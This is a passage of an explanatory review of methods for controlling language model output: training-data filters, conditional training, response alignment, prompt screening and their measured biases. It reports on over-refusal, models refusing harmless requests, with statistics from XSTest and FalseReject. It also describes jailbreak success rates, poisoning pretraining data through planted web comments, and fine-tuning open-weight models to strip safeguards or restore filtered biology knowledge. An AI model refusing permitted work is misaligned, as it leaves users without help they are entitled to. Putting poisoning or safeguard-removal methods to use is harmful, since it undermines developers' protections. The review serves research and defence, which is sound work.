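# Controlling what language models write: training data, conditional training, response alignment and the detection of harmful prompts

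## What does it mean to control generated text, and where can a developer step in?

Controlled text generation is the effort to give a language model's output a chosen property, such as a topic, tone or literary style, or to keep something out of it, such as insults or instructions for building a weapon. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, add a second condition, that the text must stay fluent, helpful and varied. A chatbot that replies "I can't answer" to every message avoids insults but fails this condition because its replies are neither helpful nor varied.

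### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text x, made of n tokens, is a product:

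p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. A training algorithm runs through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If the words "People from that town are" occur a thousand times in that text and "vermin" follows twenty times, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives "vermin" a probability of 0.02 there and writes the insult about once in fifty attempts. A lower probability would make the model a worse predictor, and further training would raise it again. The training objective treats the insult like any other continuation, so a model trained only to imitate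 web text has no setting for avoiding abuse. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) makes the same point for policymakers, explaining that these systems replicate patterns well but have no built-in check on whether an output is correct or harmful.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured how often such imitation produces toxic text. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six pretrained models continue it. Their classifier rated about 27% of the results toxic. The figure was 76% when the opening was already toxic, but the classifier read the opening and continuation together, so the opening accounts for part of that figure. More tellingly, the models added toxic text to about 12% of the openings that were not toxic. Because the researchers chose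 the cuts to provoke harm, these rates do not describe ordinary use.

Control means replacing p(x) with a probability that also depends on a condition c, such as "polite" or "about finance". Liang and colleagues write it this way:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The formula defines the goal but doesn't specify how to include c in the computation. Developers have tried to introduce it at several stages of a model's lifecycle.

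### One sentence, four points of intervention

Suppose someone posts "People from that town are vermin" on a forum. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) copies the page into an archive such as Common Crawl, from which developers draw pretraining text. When Mendu and colleagues had a language model label three million pages, it marked 4.1% of those from Common Crawl as toxic, compared with 2.1% from C4 and 3.9% from FineWeb, two datasets that their makers had already filtered. In dataset curation, the developer deletes or rewrites such pages before the model learns from them. This changes the frequencies that the model imitates, so the condition c need not appear later. But a newspaper may quote the same sentence in a report on local hostility. Mendu and colleagues put such pages in a separate class, "topical", which they would keep.

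A developer can also keep the page in the training data and put a label in front of it, such as a marker for abusive text. In conditional training, the model learns from text labelled this way, and the label, called a control code or control token, serves as c. When the model later generates text, the developer supplies the label for clean text. CTRL, which Salesforce released in 2019, is an early example.

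By the end of pretraining, the model may well be able to produce the sentence. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Response alignment is the part of fine-tuning that trains the model to answer requests in ways rated as good, either by people or against written rules. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Response alignment makes the model less likely to insult the townspeople in an answer, but it does not remove the forum page from the training data.

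Finally, a user may ask for the sentence directly, as in "Write a post calling the people of that town vermin." Prompt identification means deciding whether an incoming request is for harmful output. Either a separate classifier or the language model itself can make this decision, and a request judged harmful leads to a refusal or a warning. Ji and colleagues regard such screening as a basic defence against users without ill intent, because determined users can get round it by jailbreaking, which means wording a request to evade the restrictions.

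Developers can also intervene while the model is writing, without retraining it, by lowering the probability of "vermin" and similar tokens at each step. This is called decoding-time steering, and it needs a separate tool, such as a word list or a classifier, to recognise bad continuations.

### Three kinds of harm

The forum sentence is an example of abusive language, where the harm lies in what the words express. Researchers often use "harmful output" to mean something else. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of "harmful" in the research it surveyed, and results become hard to interpret when one label covers several problems.

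Dangerous knowledge is knowledge that a model could use to help someone cause harm. Text can convey it without being abusive, as a polite explanation of how to grow a pathogen would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at assisting with harmful biology. It adds that filtering the training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A developer who deletes every virology paper should therefore expect to affect the model's dangerous knowledge, but not whether it writes abusive text.

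Compliance with harmful requests concerns what the model does when someone asks. It does not require rare knowledge, since any fluent model can write a fraudulent email, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge it declines to share. Compliance can overlap with abusive output, because a model may write abusive text in answer to a request for it. Whether a response is harmful can also depend on context. Deng and colleagues point out that "I agree with you" is innocent until it answers a toxic remark, and they cite a study in which language models were three times as likely to agree with toxic inputs as with neutral ones.

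### How researchers measure control

Researchers usually measure abusive language with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is rude, hateful or abusive. Much of the research has relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers are expected to find the comment toxic. The score predicts how readers will react, and does not measure whether a text contains dangerous knowledge. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without notice, which changed results. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and researchers will then be unable to score new models with the classifier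 used for the older results.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, so it depends on how answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three models. Attacks that put the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword search judged the answers, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them using a published scoring guide. A keyword search typically looks for stock phrases of refusal, so it could count both a garbled reply and a refusal in an unexpected language as successes. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. With 100 sampled responses to each unchanged request, it was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the language-model judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison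 requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that cannot be compared. Comparisons between rates from different papers are suspect unless the papers used the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts of ten types, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calculates the over-refusal rate in a typical way, as the share of harmless prompts that receive a direct or indirect refusal, as labelled by a language model.

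A low over-refusal rate means little on its own, since a model that refuses nothing scores perfectly. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 refused 3.9% and 5.4% of safe prompts, but among the four models compared, those that refused fewer safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones. The rate also depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refuse 0.4 to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest and 15.2 to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts.

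The same study shows that a system's refusal rate may largely reflect something other than the model's own refusals. On one set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, a classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Prompt identification therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and a developer who retrained the model would address only the smaller share.

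The last measure is whether the control has harmed the model in other ways. Developers compare the controlled model with an otherwise similar uncontrolled one on benchmarks, which are standard tests of general ability. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses several, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Lower scores are evidence of harm, but benchmarks catch only some of it. Ji and colleagues note that data filters can erase dialects from the training text, which may barely affect scores on an academic exam.

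### How surveys divide the field

Surveys agree that control can happen at several stages, but they divide those stages differently. Kumar, Balachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm*, sort methods by the part of the system that someone can access. This matters in practice because a company that pays to use another firm's model cannot change the training data and has to work with prompts and outputs.

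| Survey | Main divisions |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Data, model, output, application |
| Deng and colleagues | Pretraining, safe alignment, inference, post-processing |
| Ji and colleagues | Pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, prompt and output controls |
| Liang and colleagues | Training stage, inference stage |
| Bengio and colleagues | Safer models, monitoring and control in use, monitoring of the wider ecosystem |

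Liang and colleagues also separate content control, which imposes hard requirements such as a given structure, from attribute control, which covers softer qualities such as sentiment, style and safety. The last division in the table's bottom row includes watermarks and detectors of AI-written text, which help people trace an output but change its content little. Conditional training has no category of its own in any of these schemes. Kumar and colleagues place it under the model, but it also depends on labelled data and on a label supplied when the model generates text, which is a good reason to treat it as a separate point of intervention.

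### Several stages in one model

Bengio and colleagues describe a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers stack several safeguards because any single one sometimes fails. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Before pretraining, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the data. It then trained a separate copy of the pretrained model for safety, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. The reward favoured answering harmless requests and either refusing harmful ones or steering them towards something safe. Reflection then merged this copy with another that it had trained for ability.

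The two goals conflicted during reinforcement learning. The safety copy's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merger then reversed part of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in compliance. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures come from Reflection's own test, so they cannot be compared directly with XSTest results.

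Beam also scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. This was the highest score of 13 open-weight models, though the next four were within a point of it. Reflection's data filters did not specifically target such knowledge, and the company says it will add filters for individual harms later. Beam can therefore refuse most harmful requests and still know a great deal that would help with some of them. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can undo the safety training of a model with public weights by fine-tuning it further. Doing this to Beam would remove the refusals and could leave the knowledge of pathogens in place.

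## How is harmful text found in training data, and what is removed by mistake?

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of pages or more, so developers have to rely on automated filters to remove harmful ones. Researchers judge a filter by its recall, the share of harmful pages that it removes, and its precision, the share of removed pages that are harmful. They need both measures because a filter that deletes everything has perfect recall but very poor precision.

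Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for descriptions of filters for harmful text in 55 technical reports on English language models. Recent reports contain few details. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but does not describe them in enough detail to reproduce them. Most public knowledge about these filters therefore comes from open datasets such as C4 and Dolma.

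### Addresses, word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter blocks web addresses. RefinedWeb, the dataset used to train the Falcon models, excludes every page from sites on a blacklist that was compiled partly automatically. This works well for a site devoted to pornography, but blocking a general forum because some threads contain insults also removes harmless threads, such as those giving gardening advice.

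Pages can also be filtered by the words they contain. The makers of C4 removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, and that it includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs. This rule removes a page of sex education but keeps "People from that town are vermin", which contains no slur or sexual term. The matches also depend heavily on the list. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over samples of Common Crawl, the C4 list mostly matched sexual words. HateBase, a list of hate terms, most often matched words such as "slave" and "blacks", but also the phrases "married to" and "of white".

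Toxicity classifiers estimate the probability that a text is toxic instead of looking for matches. Developers train a classifier on many comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, so that it learns which wording goes with which label. They then choose the score above which they discard a page. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective API gave only 0.6% of C4 documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Removing everything above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and a threshold of 0.05 left 22%. Nearly all the documents removed at the strictest threshold had scores below 0.5, which means the classifier had rated them as probably harmless.

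Different classifiers also flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check, which was used for the Pile dataset, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by a classifier used for another dataset, Dolma. Developers also can't rely on general quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, to remove harmful text. One filter modelled on Wikipedia discarded 15% of the sentences tested but kept about nine in ten of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

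### Language models as readers

A large language model can judge a whole page against a written rubric. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives an example with scores from 0 to 5. Text that scores 0 is suitable for children, text that scores 1 may include "damn" or a passing reference to alcohol, and higher scores mean less safe text. Many documents get the same score because the scale is so coarse. If the researchers want to remove a fixed amount of data and the cutoff falls among tied documents, they choose between them at random.

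Mendu and colleagues wrote instructions for separating toxic web pages from topical ones, such as news reports, and tested them on 491 pages labelled by two experts. With GPT-4o applying the instructions, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Perspective, which is designed for short comments and had to score each page in 500-character pieces. The instructions worked poorly with models for which the researchers had not tuned them. Recall fell to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Developers who reuse such instructions therefore need to test them again with the model that will apply them.

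Even GPT-4o had trouble classifying pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, such as a newspaper article that quotes a forum post. Mendu and colleagues blame such pages for the weaker results on hate and violence, where precision was 0.73 and recall was 0.61.

Running a large model over a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a smaller classifier on the labels. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters scoring 320,000 documents for this purpose, for a Hindi dataset. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, on 253,000 labelled pages. It reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, but the same larger model had labelled both the training and test pages, so these figures measure how closely HarmFormer reproduces that model's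 labels, including its mistakes. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were again reporting pages. On a separate set of short texts from OpenAI, its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84. Developers who are more concerned about missing harmful text than about false alarms can combine scorers, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which uses the more severe of two scores.

### Conditional-likelihood filtration

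Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model differently. They did not ask it for a verdict. They measured how readily it would continue a page with a hateful statement, on the reasoning that such a statement fits a page that already expresses similar views. The method has five steps:

1. Train a language model on the unfiltered data. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 366 gigabytes of web text.
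2. Write trigger phrases, short statements of the views to be removed. One of theirs was "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
3. Take an excerpt from the start of each document and add a trigger phrase to the end, keeping the whole within 384 tokens.
4. Compute the probability that the model gives to the phrase after that excerpt.
5. Repeat this for every phrase, take the document's highest score, and remove the document if the score exceeds a threshold.

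For a document excerpt d and a trigger phrase t of m tokens, the score is a logarithm of the kind of product that gives the probability of any text:

log p(t | d) = log p(t₁ | d) + log p(t₂ | d, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | d, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are never above zero, and a score closer to zero means the phrase is more likely. The example phrase is fairly likely after a page of white supremacist propaganda and very unlikely after a cake recipe. Ngo and colleagues first applied a word list and then removed documents that scored above −4.0, which left a dataset 3.7% smaller than the original.

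Eleven people at Cohere, the researchers' company, checked a sample by hand. They judged 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, about fourteen times the 0.66% rate among the rest. But 83.16% of the documents proposed for removal were harmless, and another 5.86% explained or opposed hateful views. The sample seems to have come from the top tenth of the ranking, so the final, narrower cut may have removed fewer harmless documents for each harmful one.

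A developer can aim the method at a new kind of text by writing a sentence, without collecting thousands of labelled examples. It also finds text that other tools miss, since Perspective API did not flag most of what the method removed. However, models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because news makes up so much of the training data. The method also reads only the opening of each page, so it would miss a hateful comment at the foot of a long article. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a government or movement could use it to remove its opponents' speech.

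### Whose speech disappears

In 2021 two research groups tested how relying on toxicity classifiers affects text by or about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, a small model from OpenAI. One method fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, and the other three steered or selected its output during generation. All four used the same set of online comments with human toxicity labels, so the results are relevant to any data filter built from similar labels.

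The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text, on three sets of harmless tweets. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The first set was in White-aligned English, the second contained equivalents in African American English, and the third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With a steering method called PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. Stronger control widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The strongest setting of another steering method, GeDi, raised that ratio to almost 400. Some of the general rise came from moving from comments to tweets, but that alone does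 not explain why perplexity rose more on the minority-related tweets.

Crowdworkers' judgments of the models' writing showed a similar pattern. They compared the models' continuations of the first halves of 100 tweets with the original GPT-2's. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, they preferred GeDi's only half as often for tweets in African American English as for tweets in White-aligned English.

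Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 filtered at the three thresholds described above. They reported loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher loss means worse prediction. Without filtering, loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). After filtering, it was higher for female actors. Of the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), and its loss rose the most. African American English already had a higher loss before filtering (5.53 to 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

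The classifier's errors then reappeared in the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs per model. For strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the outputs of the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower these scores would partly teach the model to avoid that word.

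Many newer filters are still more likely to discard African American English than White-aligned English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and found this bias in 13 of them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. By the paper's counts, C4's word list removed about 8% of the dataset but 37% of the documents identified as African American English.

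That 37% overstates the loss. Speakers of African American English checked samples of the texts that the program had identified as African American English, and found its features in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The speakers also judged that the list had removed many texts unfit for a model to reproduce, although they often disagreed about what was unfit.

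### Why harmless words look abusive, and a causal remedy

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to two features of the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusers also often target minorities, so the names of those minorities appear in abusive comments far more often than words like "neighbour" or "teacher". A classifier that learns from co-occurrence then treats these names as evidence of abuse. This correlation is spurious, because naming a minority does not make a sentence abusive.

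Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, propose to score a word by what happens when someone replaces it. Take every sentence s that contains the word w. Put a plausible substitute in its place to get a new sentence s′, and record how far the toxicity estimate f falls. The word's score is the average fall:

ATE(w) = average over s containing w of [ f(s) − average over substitutes of f(s′) ]

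ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from causal inference for the average difference an intervention makes. Here the intervention is the presence of the word.

A made-up example shows how this measure differs from co-occurrence. Suppose "gay" appears in 100 labelled sentences, 60 of them toxic, so its co-occurrence score is 0.6. Suppose also that a sentence's toxicity estimate is the score of its most toxic word, and that each toxic sentence contains a slur scoring 0.9. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in those sentences leaves the estimate at 0.9. In the 40 harmless sentences, such as "My gay neighbour grows roses", "gay" is the highest-scoring word, so the estimate is 0.6. Replacing it might lower the estimate to 0.05, a fall of 0.55. The average fall across all 100 sentences is 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.22, well below the co-occurrence score.

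The general proof follows the same route. Let p be the share of sentences containing w that carry a toxic label, which is also the word's co-occurrence score. In the toxic sentences, a share p of the total, a more toxic word elsewhere sets the estimate, so replacing w cannot lower it. In the harmless sentences, a share 1 − p, replacing w can lower the estimate by at most the word's own score, p. Therefore

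ATE(w) ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)

This expression has a maximum of 0.25, when p is one half, so a filter with a threshold above 0.25 would never discard a sentence merely because it contained such a word.

The most important condition for the bound is that every toxic sentence containing w also contains a word with a higher toxicity score. This condition fails for abuse that uses no slur, such as a sneer in which "gay" is itself the insult. The proof also requires a simple classifier that gives a sentence the score of its most toxic word, so it does not cover neural networks that read words in combination. Madhavan and Wadhawan also assume that a substitute is less toxic than the rest of the sentence, but the upper bound holds without this assumption because a more toxic substitute would only reduce the fall.

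In their experiments on one set of labelled comments, the score for "gay" fell from 0.470 to 0.167 with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and from 0.653 to 0.204 with a more complex one. But three small neural networks had given "Black" a score of zero, and its causal scores were slightly higher, at 0.059 to 0.097. The experiments did not use these single-word scores to filter a corpus and train a language model. Scoring words one at a time also does little to help classify the forum post, since "vermin" is harmless on a pest controller's website and becomes an insult only when the sentence applies it to people.

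### An audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, models that screen requests and answers once a chatbot is in use. The filters were the C4 word list, HateBase, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. All seven rated sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin.

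The audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. Among the filters, the C4 word list agreed most with the guardrails, at 0.50 for two of them and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. In 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters are not designed to detect. But MD-Judge also flagged 2,948 of these sentences for toxic language or harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters are designed to detect.

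The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender (not transgender) people. The C4 list flagged 76.8% and 48.5% respectively, and Llama Guard 38.1% and 21.5%. The same four systems flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. HateBase flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and the Dolma classifier barely distinguished the groups. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how much ordinary text the systems would remove. That also calls for caution over the most striking result, that the C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and Llama Guard 95.9%. Rates so close to 100% could arise if most of the sentences came from one kind of page.

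Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They were asked to weigh the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it, and did not simply rate its toxicity. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these are not error rates for web text in general. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, a kappa of 0.46. Their most common reasons were:

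| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

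Several of the texts that the students thought the filters had wrongly kept were advertisements. All four filters passed one for webcam sex performers and another for cannabis sweets, neither of which contains a slur. The Dolma classifier also flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, and a student objected that removing it would deprive patients of health information. The students would have kept a partisan sentence accusing Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. Every filter passed it, but every guardrail flagged it, so this kind of mistake would affect only a chatbot in use, not its training data.

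The students' standard was not always clear. They marked the webcam advertisement for removal because it objectified sex workers, but wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Even with a more accurate classifier, someone would still have to decide whether avoiding objectification matters more than representing sex workers.

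### Text planted to get through

Most harmful text on the web was written without filters in mind. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether someone could influence a future model by leaving comments on other people's websites. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages, not live sites, and followed it through the kind of processing used to build open datasets.

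Most pages have no comment section, and later stages discarded most of those that do. By one estimate, planted text would reach the final dataset from slightly more than one page in a thousand. That is still about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one recent open dataset. The filters were not significantly more likely to remove planted comments than genuine ones. They score each document as a whole, so a short comment below a respectable article is more likely to pass because of the article's quality. Planted text can also be polite and fluent, such as a claim that one company's products are better than another's, and so contain nothing toxic for a classifier to detect.

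In small models trained to test this, such text shifted the models' preferences between companies, though later fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger ones. The estimate is based on simulation and a single set of filters, and commercial developers may process their data differently. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers split comments from the main text and filter them separately, or compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Website owners can help by requiring people to log in before they post.

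## What happens to a model when harmful text is kept out of its training?

The clearest evidence concerns dangerous knowledge. To measure a filter's effect, researchers train one model on all the data and an otherwise identical model on the filtered data. They then compare what the two models know and test how easily someone could teach the second model what the filter removed. Each version of a filter needs its own expensive pretraining run, so most models in these experiments are small.

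### Removing biology that could help with weapons

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, investigated whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate phase with more instructional and specialist text. Their filter had two stages:

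1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive topics. A simple program searched every training document for these terms and passed about 92% of them without further checks, because they contained fewer than two.
2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and discarded those that it scored above a threshold.

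The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter setting, which skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the last. The milder setting filtered the main phase the same way but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96%. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

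The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. One question is which mutations appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Models can often guess the answers, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

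In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Filtering caused no apparent loss on general benchmarks outside biology, including tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so the experiment doesn't show what filtering would do to a model with expert knowledge.

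### Teaching the model what it missed

Most safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning designed to undo them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore their filtered models' missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtering held up throughout, against more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive topics, probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that remains in the model, whereas a filtered model has little to recover.

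The ten thousand steps of the attack still took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining such text would be.

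Filtering would matter less if people could easily find the missing data and train the model on it. Evo 2, a DNA sequence model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the result doesn't show how much protection the filter gave.

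Developers might also use the excluded text. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether periodic updates during pretraining, designed to suppress a subject, make that subject harder to learn later. It mainly compares these updates with filtering.

### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model trained without harmful text can still use harmful information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods protect against different attacks. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

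This limits the value of filtering for models that can search the web. A person with the same search tool could find the same pages, so such a model might add little, but the question is open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that human experts search their own field better than beginners do. A model trained without virology texts may likewise be worse at finding and combining the right papers. The paper says there is no known direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues' test supplied abstracts that already contained the answers, so it measured reading comprehension, which is easier than finding and combining papers.

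### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. If a long article on farming contains one paragraph about a dangerous pathogen, the filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire article. Keeping it can matter, because a model can learn even from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

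Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They tested two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never sees it.

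The method requires a label for every token, and nobody could write billions of these by hand. Rathi and Radford produced the first labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as references to drugs. The labelling had four steps:

1. Language models described what each feature responds to and selected the medical ones. After a quality check, 600 features remained.
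2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. The label spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and this step repeated until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase.
4. A much smaller classifier learned from 8.2 million labelled tokens and then labelled the rest of the training data. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

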